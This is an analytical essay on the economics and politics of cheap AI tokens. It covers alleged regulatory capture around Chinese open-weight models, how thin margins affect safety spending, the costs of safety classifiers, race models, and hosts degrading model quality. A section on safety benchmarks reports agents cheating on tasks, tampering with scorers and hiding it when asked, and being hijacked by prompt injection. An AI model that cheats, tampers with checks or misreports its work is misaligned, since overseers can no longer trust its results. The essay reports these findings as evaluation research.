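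Such warnings could move buyers to American models without a ban. Suppose a bank saves $150,000 a year by using a Chinese model. If its lawyers see a 2% chance that a regulator will later cost the bank $10 million in inquiries and replacement work, the expected loss is $200,000. That is more than the bank saves, so it switches to an American model, and no official has to show that the Chinese one is dangerous. Truth on the Market calls this protectionism without the usual burden of proof, since a dumping claim would at least require evidence of underpricing and injury.

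Many readers took the forecast as a request. The entrepreneur Will Manidis called it a proposal to remove a cheaper competitor to OpenAI or Anthropic from the American market, and Matt Stoller, who writes about monopoly, used the phrase "corporate communism". Both remarks appear in *China has all but caught up*, an essay by the AI critic Gary Marcus, who expected such a "regulatory moat" to raise prices, slow progress and crush American startups for the sake of two companies. David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, wrote two days after Ball's post that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

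The post doesn't show that Ball wanted any of this. He wrote that he might be fine with open weights at K3's level of risk, he later denied proposing a regulatory moat, and he opposes a ban. Marcus reports the denial but leaves Ball's intent open. Mowshowitz, who takes Ball's side, concedes in thezvi that the post was also "a subtle hint" about how the White House could do it. The fairest reading is that Ball was forecasting a policy he hadn't endorsed, with some practical detail on how it could work.

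Ball pointed out that several federal departments, NASA and Congress had already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, replied that Congress had passed a law that covered only DeepSeek, restricted some of its uses and allowed waivers. The difference between a statute and an informal warning matters for regulatory capture because only the statute goes through a public vote.

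### The bans that officials considered

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that officials considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could have put Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could have issued an advisory against the labs.
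- An executive order could have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department also drafted rules based on its powers over supply chains.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. Some of them had left by July 2026, when K3 revived the idea.

The best evidence that the labs were behind the push to ban open-source models comes from one unnamed person close to the administration, who told Axios that leading AI labs "or their allies" turned up every three to five months with an idea for a ban. If accurate, this would show the action and intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for. But the source named no lab, and "allies" is vague. Mowshowitz says flatly that OpenAI and Anthropic aren't driving the push.

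The labs would probably gain from a restriction on Chinese open-weight models. Open-weight models took about 26% of spending on OpenRouter, and Chinese developers supplied 87% of open-weight use. If Chinese and American open models cost about the same per token, the Chinese ones took roughly 23% of spending. If all of that money moved to closed models, their revenue on OpenRouter would rise by about 30%. The real gain would be smaller, since some customers would choose American open models or buy less, and the labs make many of their sales elsewhere. Restrictions could also slow the adoption of AI and squeeze the labs' margins, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

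A ban could also have an honest security purpose, though the evidence on K3 was weak. In July the British and American government testing institutes jointly found that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Supporters of a ban have a better example in the Zhipu model that worried the House chairmen in September.

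As of November, officials had not restricted or punished the Chinese AI companies, so critics can accuse the labs of, at most, attempted regulatory capture.

### A rule to name and shame

By then the administration was discussing a milder measure. The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had talked about making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage reliance on the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

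This is close to what Ball forecast, but Ball expected agencies to publish vague suspicions, and here companies would publish facts. Those facts could still mislead. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that its few Chinese ones run only through approved American providers. A notice reading "this company uses Qwen" would omit both points. The same notice about Thomson Reuters, the news agency's Canadian owner, would omit that the company heavily retrained Qwen and runs it on its own systems. Reuters also found an Alibaba model on a US government website, where it helped people search proposed regulations.

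Moolenaar welcomed the idea and said that risks remain even when American companies run the models themselves. Reducing those risks is a real public purpose, but it suggests a different rule. To find a flawed model, a security team needs to know the exact version, who altered it and where it runs, whether the model is American or Chinese. A notice aimed at customers and limited to Chinese models would help American competitors much more than it would help security teams.

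### Public money for free models

The charge against the other side also rests largely on Ball's post, where he describes the people who lobbied him for a huge federally funded data centre. They told him that AI couldn't progress unless startups could train models there at public expense and give them away. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that some of the loudest critics of regulatory capture want it for themselves.

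The story has the same weakness as the one about labs pitching bans. It comes only from Ball, who told it under his own name but names nobody else, and who now works for a company that such a data centre would hurt.

Nvidia has a motive to support a free model because people need chips to run it. Suppose the government spends $100 million on training a model, and the model leads companies to buy an extra $400 million of Nvidia chips. At a gross margin of 70%, Nvidia earns $280 million in gross profit, nearly three times what it would get from a direct $100 million grant. Nvidia gains nothing if the companies would have bought the same chips anyway to run other models.

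Public computing benefits the company that supplies the chips just as much when more startups share it. If 50 startups apply instead of five, each gets less, but the supplier sells just as many chips, so it has no reason to ask the government to limit who qualifies. Oil companies receiving a subsidy would have had a reason to ask for limits, because new refineries would have taken a share of the money.

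### The open-weights letter

The public version of this lobbying is much more modest. Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, written while the administration was considering a ban, urges policymakers to widen access to computing for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also asks them to treat distillation as a normal technique and to address unlawful copying through narrower measures. The letter gives no budget, so "expanding access to compute" could mean a small research grant or Ball's enormous data centre.

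The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By 2 August it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Willison says Microsoft shepherded it, while Axios says in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led it. Microsoft rents out computers and Nvidia sells the chips inside them, so both would gain from more open models.

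Many of the other signatories would too. The Nvidia letter's later signatories include Together AI and DigitalOcean, which sell access to K3, and DoorDash, which routes some internal tasks through Kimi. A company that saves money with Qwen has a selfish reason to oppose a ban, and its customers may share that reason, but this doesn't make the signatories' arguments wrong.

OpenAI and Google signed within days, which counts against Sacks's claim that the leading closed labs want to eliminate open models. But signing required little of them, since the letter wouldn't oblige them to publish anything or change their terms of service, and both already offer some open-weight models. Their signatures are evidence of what they were willing to defend in public, but they could still have lobbied for something else in private. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

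### Anthropic's position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a statement on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He said that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals or the Chinese military from using them.

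Amodei asked the government for three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He agreed with much of the open letter, including its points about competition and customer control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that wide access would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence could take years.

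All three measures would also hurt Anthropic's competitors. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the focus on distillation an indirect way to eliminate Anthropic's main open-source rivals, and says the US government's claim that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 was technically weak. Moonshot denies the claim. The article proposes sending such complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing imports. But under the ClearCorrect ruling on digital transmissions, the commission probably couldn't block downloads unless Congress changed the law.

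The test of intent gives mixed results. Amodei had set out the same fears in an essay six months before the dispute, so he didn't invent them in response to K3. He also rejected the ban, the favour Stigler would have expected a lab to want most. But public statements are easy to make, and a company can sincerely believe in a policy that also makes it money.

Mandatory safety testing can be useful and still favour large companies. The economist Sam Peltzman made this point about drug trials and bank regulation, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). If a test costs $5 million, a lab that sells 1,000 trillion tokens with the tested model pays half a cent per million tokens. A startup that sells 50 trillion pays 10 cents per million, which could wipe out its margin in the market for cheap tokens. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as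 those from startups and universities. That would protect most small developers, but not one whose open model approached the frontier, the kind of model most likely to take customers from Anthropic.

Sacks has a broader complaint about testing. In June Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* quotes Sacks blaming the push for "bureaucratic controls" partly on "companies seeking regulatory capture". But Anthropic's own models would face the same tests, and the rule could keep its best model off the market, so profit alone seems unlikely to explain the proposal.

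### The exemption for open models

The only policy that had clearly changed by August favoured open models. An executive order in June had led to a framework under which the government checks advanced models for cybersecurity risks. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three unnamed people in reporting that the framework would cover the top products of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the administration didn't plan to publish the framework, and that its text cannot be read as restricting open models after their release.

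The exemption favours every developer of open-weight models, including Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese labs, and the companies that host those models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to President Biden, told Axios that the exemption might help Chinese developers, probably against the administration's wishes. Kyle Chan thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

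The size of the advantage depends on how voluntary the vetting really is. If a lab can decline, or can share its model while its own tests are still running, it loses almost nothing. But Ball described the system in July as "a de facto licensing regime". If a review delayed a model that would earn $150 million a month, while a rival's open model came out on schedule, a month's delay would cost the lab $150 million.

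Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for industry pressure that weakens a rule, as opposed to pressure for rules that keep rivals out. The exemption could be an example. Reports of it appeared 12 days after the open letter asked for something very similar, and many of the signatories gain from it. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of checking models before release, since nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

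There is also a more innocent explanation for why the framework leaves out Moonshot. The framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the White House, and Moonshot had no such reason to submit K3. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. But this doesn't explain why the framework also leaves out Meta, which could submit an open model before release as easily as OpenAI submits a closed one. The evidence for capture is better here than for the abandoned bans, because there is a policy and a public request for it, but nobody has shown that the request caused the policy.

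### Safeguards

Stigler thought preaching to regulators was useless because they respond to whoever supports and rewards them. A safeguard therefore has to make a favour harder to hide or less valuable to the company that wants it. Just Security proposes a safeguard that would admit any model to the American market if it passed the same safety tests, whatever its country of origin. An American lab then couldn't use the tests to shut out only Chinese models, and a developer couldn't escape them by publishing its weights.

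Someone still has to write the tests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who know little about AI turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the outcome. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. It would have the expertise, but the labs could end up writing the tests that their smaller rivals have to pass. The government already has its own testers, who have examined K3, and paying for more of them would make officials less dependent on the labs.

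The table applies the same questions to the main measures.

| Measure | Who gains | Who pays | Safeguard against capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models | Frontier labs and American open-weight developers | Businesses that use the models, and hosts that sell them | Published evidence of harm, and an end date unless Congress renews the ban |
| Informal warnings about Chinese models | American suppliers to banks and other regulated firms | Those firms, through higher prices | Publication of the technical evidence, with a right of reply |
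| Disclosure of Chinese models | American developers | Companies that use Chinese models | The same disclosure for every model, including who runs it |
| Mandatory safety testing | The public, and large labs that can spread the cost | Developers, with small ones paying most per token | A threshold based on capability, government testers, and help with fees for small developers |
| Exemption of open models from vetting | Open-weight developers (including Chinese ones), hosts and chip makers | Closed labs through delays, and the public if a dangerous model gets out | The same capability threshold for open and closed models |
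| Federal computing for open-weight developers | Selected startups, chip makers and cloud companies | Taxpayers, and frontier labs through lost sales | Open competition, awards in stages, and a duty to publish the weights |
| Federal preference for American open models | Their developers and hosts | Agencies, if the models cost more or work less well | Published comparisons of price and performance before each purchase |
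| Payments to frontier labs for cheap tokens | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Taxpayers, and open-weight rivals through lost sales | Tenders open to every supplier, with the price to users fixed in the contract |
| Legal right to distil American models | American startups, and hosts of their models | Frontier labs | Safety tests for the copies, and a review of whether prices fell |
| Cap on token prices | Buyers who can still get tokens | Labs, and buyers who can't get tokens | Independent audits of serving costs, and an early end date |

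## Effects on safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a lab spends on testing, safeguards, monitoring and alignment research, which tries to make models do what their developers intend. For example, Google's report on one leading model, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), covers training, filters that run while the model answers, monitoring of accounts after launch, a scheme for trusted users, and outside tests for dangerous abilities.

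Safety research and testing cost about the same however many of a model's tokens a lab sells, while filters and monitoring add a cost to every request. Lower token prices put pressure on both kinds of spending. They also change who can afford to misuse AI or defend against misuse, and perhaps how quickly labs develop the next model. Together, these changes have mixed effects on safety.

### Thin margins and the safety budget

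The labs' accounts don't list safety spending separately. If safety took, for example, 5% of the $8.6 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in the first quarter, it cost $430 million. A 20% price cut with no extra sales would have reduced the company's margin by $1.14 billion, more than twice that amount.

Even with cheaper tokens, OpenAI could have kept its full safety budget, because investors already paid for most of its research. Whether it would have done so depends on what executives cut first. Safety work is easy to cut because skipping a test usually has no visible result, while delaying a model loses customers immediately.

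*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives a second reason to worry about thin margins. It argues that a price above cost gives a company future profits to lose if customers catch it lowering quality. Suppose cutting its testing would save a lab $50 million but raise the chance of a scandal by 10 percentage points. If the scandal would destroy $1 billion of future profit, the expected loss is $100 million, so the lab keeps testing. If competition has reduced that future profit to $300 million, the expected loss is only $30 million, so the lab cuts the tests.

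This works only if customers leave after a safety failure. They probably would if an agent deleted their files, but they might not if the model helped a stranger commit fraud.

Lower token prices could also help safety researchers get server time, for which they compete with customers. If an hour on a server brings in $30 from premium customers, using it for safety experiments costs the lab $30 in lost sales. If prices fall and the hour brings in only $12, the experiments cost the lab $12. But a lab that badly needs money may still sell the hour to customers.

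### Airline profits and accidents

The best-known evidence that thin margins harm safety comes from airlines. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose compared the accident rates of 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year, controlling for factors such as experience and route type. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among the smaller carriers. An operating margin five percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate roughly 5% lower.

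Pressure on profits has a modest effect on safety investment, and accident rates kept falling after Congress let airlines set their own fares in 1978. Better aircraft and continued federal safety regulation could outweigh that pressure.

An airline also has stronger reasons to be careful than an AI lab does. A crash kills its own customers and crew, destroys an expensive aircraft, and leads to a public investigation that usually finds the cause. Much of the harm from AI may fall on people who never bought a token, and possibly nobody will trace it to a particular model, so a fall in margins could do more damage in AI than it did in aviation. However, the airlines Rose studied had to rely mainly on fares, while frontier labs can use investors' money to fund safety work through years of losses.

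### What safeguards add to each request

Safety filters use computing power that a competitor can save by leaving them out. Anthropic has published unusually precise figures for its classifiers, models that check conversations and block help with weapons capable of mass casualties. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that the first deployable version increased the computing needed to serve Claude by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the safeguard made the models more expensive to use and frustrated people whose harmless questions it blocked.

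*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company made a much cheaper successor. The researchers began with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request. It protected better than the original pair of classifiers but cost about 50% more.

A classifier about a third the size of the larger one checked all traffic first and passed on only about 10% of it. If checking everything with the larger classifier costs $1, checking everything with the smaller one costs about 33 cents and checking the remaining 10% with the larger one costs about 10 cents, for a total of about 43 cents. With newer models and better engineering, the total fell to less than a fifth of what the larger classifier cost alone.

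The last step was to replace the first check with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers Claude already produces while writing its answer. The finished system used over 40 times less computing than the single classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. If the single classifier added about 36% to computing (one and a half times 23.7%), the finished system adds about 0.9%. This calculation is rough because the classifiers guarded different Claude models at different stages, but Anthropic also puts the overhead at roughly 1%.

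This difference in overhead determines whether a company selling cheap tokens can afford the safeguard. If a host spends 20 cents to serve a million tokens and charges 25 cents, a 23.7% overhead adds 4.7 cents to its costs and removes nearly all of its 5-cent margin, while a 1% overhead adds only 0.2 cents.

Safeguards can add a higher percentage to the cost of serving a small model. A separate classifier that costs 1 cent per million tokens adds 0.1% to a serving cost of $10 per million tokens, but 5% to a serving cost of 20 cents. A probe largely avoids this problem because it reuses the computation of the model it monitors.

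A host doesn't have to develop its own classifier either. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier that returns a safe or unsafe verdict and the suspected type of harm. Specialized chips could make such checks even faster. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) estimate in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* that a chip designed by their company but not yet manufactured would return a verdict in a millisecond or less, 38–39 times faster than Nvidia's B300.

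Cost is therefore a weak excuse for leaving out narrow filters. Broader monitoring may cost more, since an agent can work for hours and take harmful steps that look innocent individually. Someone also has to investigate the alerts, and a cheap host may have no staff for that.

### Hospitals competing with and without fixed prices

Token buyers can easily compare prices but can't easily see how well a provider monitors misuse. English hospitals once competed under similar conditions. From 1991 they sought contracts from local health authorities and some family doctors, and negotiated over price as well as service.

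*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) compared British hospitals that had many nearby rivals with those that had few during the 1990s, when the government first promoted competition and then played it down. Competition increased death rates after heart attacks but shortened waiting times. Buyers could see waiting times, but the government didn't publish hospitals' death rates until 1999. Hospitals seem to have shortened waiting times at the expense of aspects of care that buyers couldn't check.

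The government revived competition in 2006, but this time patients could choose among hospitals, and the hospital received a fixed national price for each treatment. In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), Zack Cooper and colleagues compared areas with more and less competition before and after the change. Where competition was one standard deviation stronger, the death rate after heart attacks fell about 0.3 percentage points a year faster. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper reached a similar conclusion in *Death by Market Power* (2013), and found no increase in costs.

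Critics pointed out that heart attack patients don't usually choose their hospital, because an ambulance takes them to the nearest one. The researchers treated heart attack deaths as a sign of how well the whole hospital was run, an assumption that is plausible but hard to prove.

The studies are consistent with the worry that price competition weakens quality that buyers can't see, but they give much less support to fixing token prices. Hospitals can attract patients with better care because patients benefit from it. A safeguard against weapons advice mostly protects people other than the customer, and some customers would prefer a model that refuses less. If prices were fixed, labs would probably compete harder on speed and ability, and perhaps on how rarely their models refuse. A price cap, unlike the hospital tariff, would also still let sellers undercut one another.

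### Cheap tokens for attackers and defenders

Price matters most for misuse that takes many attempts and earns little from each. At Fable 5.2's list price, an average agent request costs about 12 cents when most of its input is cached. A fraudster who needs 10,000 such requests to find one victim pays $1,200. At OpenRouter's average price in late November, the same number of tokens costs about $120, so taking $500 from each victim becomes profitable.

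Fraudsters also need a model that will help them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request from federal testers for help with hacking and online scams, including romance fraud. Comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Cheap tokens would therefore add less to fraud if they came from a model with strong safeguards than if they came from the DeepSeek model.

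The price of tokens hardly matters to someone willing to try building a biological weapon, because they would pay the premium rate. The model's ability and safeguards matter far more. A policy of publishing a dangerous model's weights could therefore do much more harm than making a model with safeguards cheaper.

Defenders also gain from low prices, and they often need more tokens than attackers do because they have to check a whole program, while an attacker needs only one flaw. If a full check takes 5 billion input tokens, it costs $40,000 on Fable without caching and about $750 on DeepSeek's V4 Flash at off-peak rates. A volunteer project might be able to afford $750, though the cheaper model will probably miss some flaws that Fable would find.

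Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Project Glasswing, which let a small group of companies use Mythos Preview before the public could. *Moonshot's Red Queen* doubts that a programme suited to 100 companies could work for 10,000. It suggests that once an open model is likely to have the same ability within months, withholding that ability from defenders may become riskier than sharing it. Defenders can't patch people the way they patch software, so for biology the essay instead suggests controls on the materials an attacker would need.

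### Slower development

Ball regards lower investment in frontier models as the main drawback of cheap open models. Someone who thinks AI is advancing faster than safety research could see the same effect as a benefit. If labs buy fewer chips and the next generation of models takes 12 months instead of nine, safety researchers have three more months to prepare.

Extra time helps a lab's safety researchers only if the lab doesn't cut their budget. A lab that cuts its safety budget by a quarter over the same period pays for as much safety work in 12 months as it used to pay for in nine. The extra time might still help governments and outside researchers, whose budgets don't depend on the lab.

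Cheap competing models can also make it more expensive for the leading lab to delay a release. Anthropic could hold back Mythos Preview in April partly because no rival sold anything like it. *Moonshot's Red Queen* suggests that open models may now arrive about five months after a leading lab finishes the first stage of training. If testing takes two of those months, the lab has three left in which to charge premium prices, and another two-month delay would leave only one.

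So far there is little sign of the slowdown itself, since the labs' spending commitments kept growing after K3 came out.

### A model of a safety race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

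A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter *e*, called enmity, measures how much worse losing is than winning. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *μ*, and nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. A team that adds a little safety gains if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. But every bit of added safety also lowers its chance of winning, at a rate of 1/*μ*, and each lost victory costs it *s* × *e*. The team stops adding safety when the gain equals the loss, so 1/*n* = *s* × *e* ÷ *μ*, or:

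**s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1**

When two teams compete with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With four teams, the chance rises to 75%. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, both choose full safety.

More information can increase the risk of disaster. If two teams know each other's ability, the leader has to give up enough safety to deter the other from trying to win with even less. It therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster rises from one-half to two-thirds.

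In this model, support for cheap American AI would add competitors, which raises the risk of disaster. It might also reduce the commercial reward for finishing first, which would lower *e* and therefore the risk. If a fourth team joins three others and *e* falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the two effects cancel out and the chance of disaster stays at about 58%. If *e* falls only to 0.7, the chance rises to 64%. The prospect of a military advantage or the wish to shape the future would keep *e* high even if labs earned nothing from tokens.

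The model has one race, one winner and no sales along the way, so it can't show what happens when thin margins shrink a safety budget. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closer because it includes the price of computing. In its model, developers divide their spending between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, more expensive computing improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does.

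They also found that a subsidy for the more productive developer was often better for safety than the same subsidy for its competitors. This weakens the case for the House chairmen's plan, which would mostly help companies trying to catch up. But helping a developer that was only somewhat more productive or more careful could increase the danger by intensifying the race.

Jensen and colleagues model a race but leave out customers who choose between sellers on price. Klein and Leffler include such customers but don't model a race. Without a model that includes both, nobody can calculate whether cheaper tokens would raise or lower total risk.

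### Do cheaper models cheat more?

If low prices led developers to neglect safety, cheap models might behave worse. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages results from 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file another team was still using. Tampering with the program that scores the work also counts as cheating.

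| Model | Developer | Position in the range | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Flagship | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Cheaper line of the same generation | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Flagship | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Half of Fable's list price | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Current generation | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Predecessor of Opus 5.5 | 14.1% |
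| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Current generation | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | – | – | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | Closed model | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Cheaper line of an earlier generation | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheap model, cheats nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but its low price may not be the reason, because the two models come from different companies and generations. Google released Flash on 2 September (Doshi and Popa, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*), more than two months before Astra's release.

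Comparisons within one company show almost no effect of price on cheating. Sol cheated about as rarely as Astra, and Opus 5.5 had the same rate as Fable. Opus 5.5 also cheated much less than Opus 5, although it costs 20% less. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences among the models that cheated least mean little. A lab that has learned to train an honest flagship model can apparently use much of that work in its cheaper models.

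Open-weight models did worse than the best closed ones, though some cheated less than the closed Grok 4.7. The gap was clearer for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that testers using 15 different attacks hijacked Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, against 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But these models differ in developer as well as price, so the gap may not be due to price alone.

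Safety scores on an older test also don't track price. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists average safety scores out of 1. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 scored 0.79, Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.48, and the closed Grok 4 scored 0.40.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests in July. All five leading models the institute tested cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers.

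### Safety conditions on a subsidy

A government that pays for cheap tokens can require safety work that customers wouldn't pay for. The simplest requirement is to test a model before release and publish the results. For a subsidised open-weight model, the contract would also have to let officials stop the release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A developer could therefore spend $100 million on training and be unable to release the model. Testing at several points during training would reduce that risk, since officials could stop paying early.

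The government would need its own testers. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust operation at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models. A subsidy of 5 cents per million tokens on OpenRouter's traffic would cost about nine times as much. The office's parent agency can't make its guidelines binding, but other agencies can write them into contracts, as the Pentagon did with guidance on protecting sensitive information.

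Officials could also require every subsidised host to run a classifier. For the host with a serving cost of 20 cents, the first version of Anthropic's system would use up 4.7 cents of a 5-cent subsidy, leaving 0.3 cents to lower the price. A system with an overhead of 1% would leave 4.8 cents. The rule would apply only to hosts that took the subsidy, so others could still run the same open weights without the classifier.

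If the federal government provided free computing, it could reserve a tenth of the machine time for safety research. A training run that would have taken 90 days would then take 100. The reservation would be harder to evade than a rule that developers spend a certain share of their budget on safety, which a company could meet by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work.

A demanding condition can also drive away the companies the programme needs. If passing the tests costs a developer more than the subsidy is worth, it will turn down the money and release the model untested. Conditions therefore work best when the subsidy is large or the law requires every developer to take the same tests.

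Choosing a pass mark would also be difficult. Just Security calls for standards that cover resistance to prompt injection, among other things, and expects that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL would also fail, according to Gray Swan's figures, and Nemotron is one of the few American open-weight families available to replace the Chinese models. The government would have to pay for fixes before release, accept a weaker standard, or wait longer for a cheap American model.

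## Effects on model quality

A provider under pressure to lower its prices can produce the same answers with less computing. It can also sell worse answers under the same model name and hope customers don't notice. Outsiders can easily confuse the two because the engineering is often the same.

### Four ways to cut serving costs

A provider can fit a model on fewer chips by storing its parameters at lower precision. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding can change the model's answers, and Chan mentions research showing that extremely low precision makes them worse. But a host that runs Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at 4 bits isn't reducing its quality, because Moonshot released the model in a 4-bit format.

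A provider can also send some requests to a smaller or older model. Suppose it spends 20 cents to serve a million tokens and charges 25 cents. If it secretly moves a tenth of its requests to a model that costs a fifth as much to run, it saves 1.6 cents per million tokens and raises its margin by about a third. Customers might welcome the switch if the provider announced it and moved only easy questions.

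Limiting how long a model reasons can save much more. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that when models reason before answering, the reasoning accounts for a median of 94.7% of the cost, and that higher effort often adds little accuracy. At that median, halving the reasoning would save about 47% of the cost, which is an efficiency gain on a formatting job but probably a loss on a hard proof. A provider that bills by the token has little incentive to cut reasoning secretly, because it earns more when the model reasons for longer. A flat subscription or a cap on the price of a task would create that incentive. Limiting context, the amount of text a model can take into account, saves memory but can make an agent lose track of earlier files.

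Finally, a provider can process more customers' requests together. The chips then read the model's parameters from memory once for the whole group, which makes each token cheaper to produce. Each customer waits longer, but the quality of the answers should barely change.

### What customers can notice

Customers can time responses, try a long document and often count the reasoning tokens on their bills, but lower numerical precision is harder to detect. According to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), whether a cut to 4 bits can be detected from the answers depends on the model and the test questions.

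Partial swaps are also hard to catch, because most answers still come from the right model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scored each answer by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it, then counted the very surprising ones. In simulated audits of 200 requests, a cheaper model answered one request in ten. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate ordinary differences between hosts, never caught the swap. The new test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, for less than 16 cents in API charges. It failed almost completely in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model and the answers were long. Eight real services running at 4 bits also nearly always passed the new test when the answers were short.

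This kind of test requires a copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT. A customer of a closed model can compare today's answers with last month's, but can't tell whether the lab changed the model, its precision or its hidden instructions.

### Tests of competing hosts

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports an early audit of hosts, run in the summer of 2024. It covered 31 services from nine companies, and each service sold one of four Llama models from Meta. For each service, the researchers collected about ten answers to each of 20–25 prompts and compared the text with answers from Meta's published weights. Eleven services differed from the original by more than chance would explain, some by as much as a completely different model would have. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could alter the answers. Different answers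 aren't necessarily worse, though, and differences in the text only moderately predicted differences in coding accuracy.

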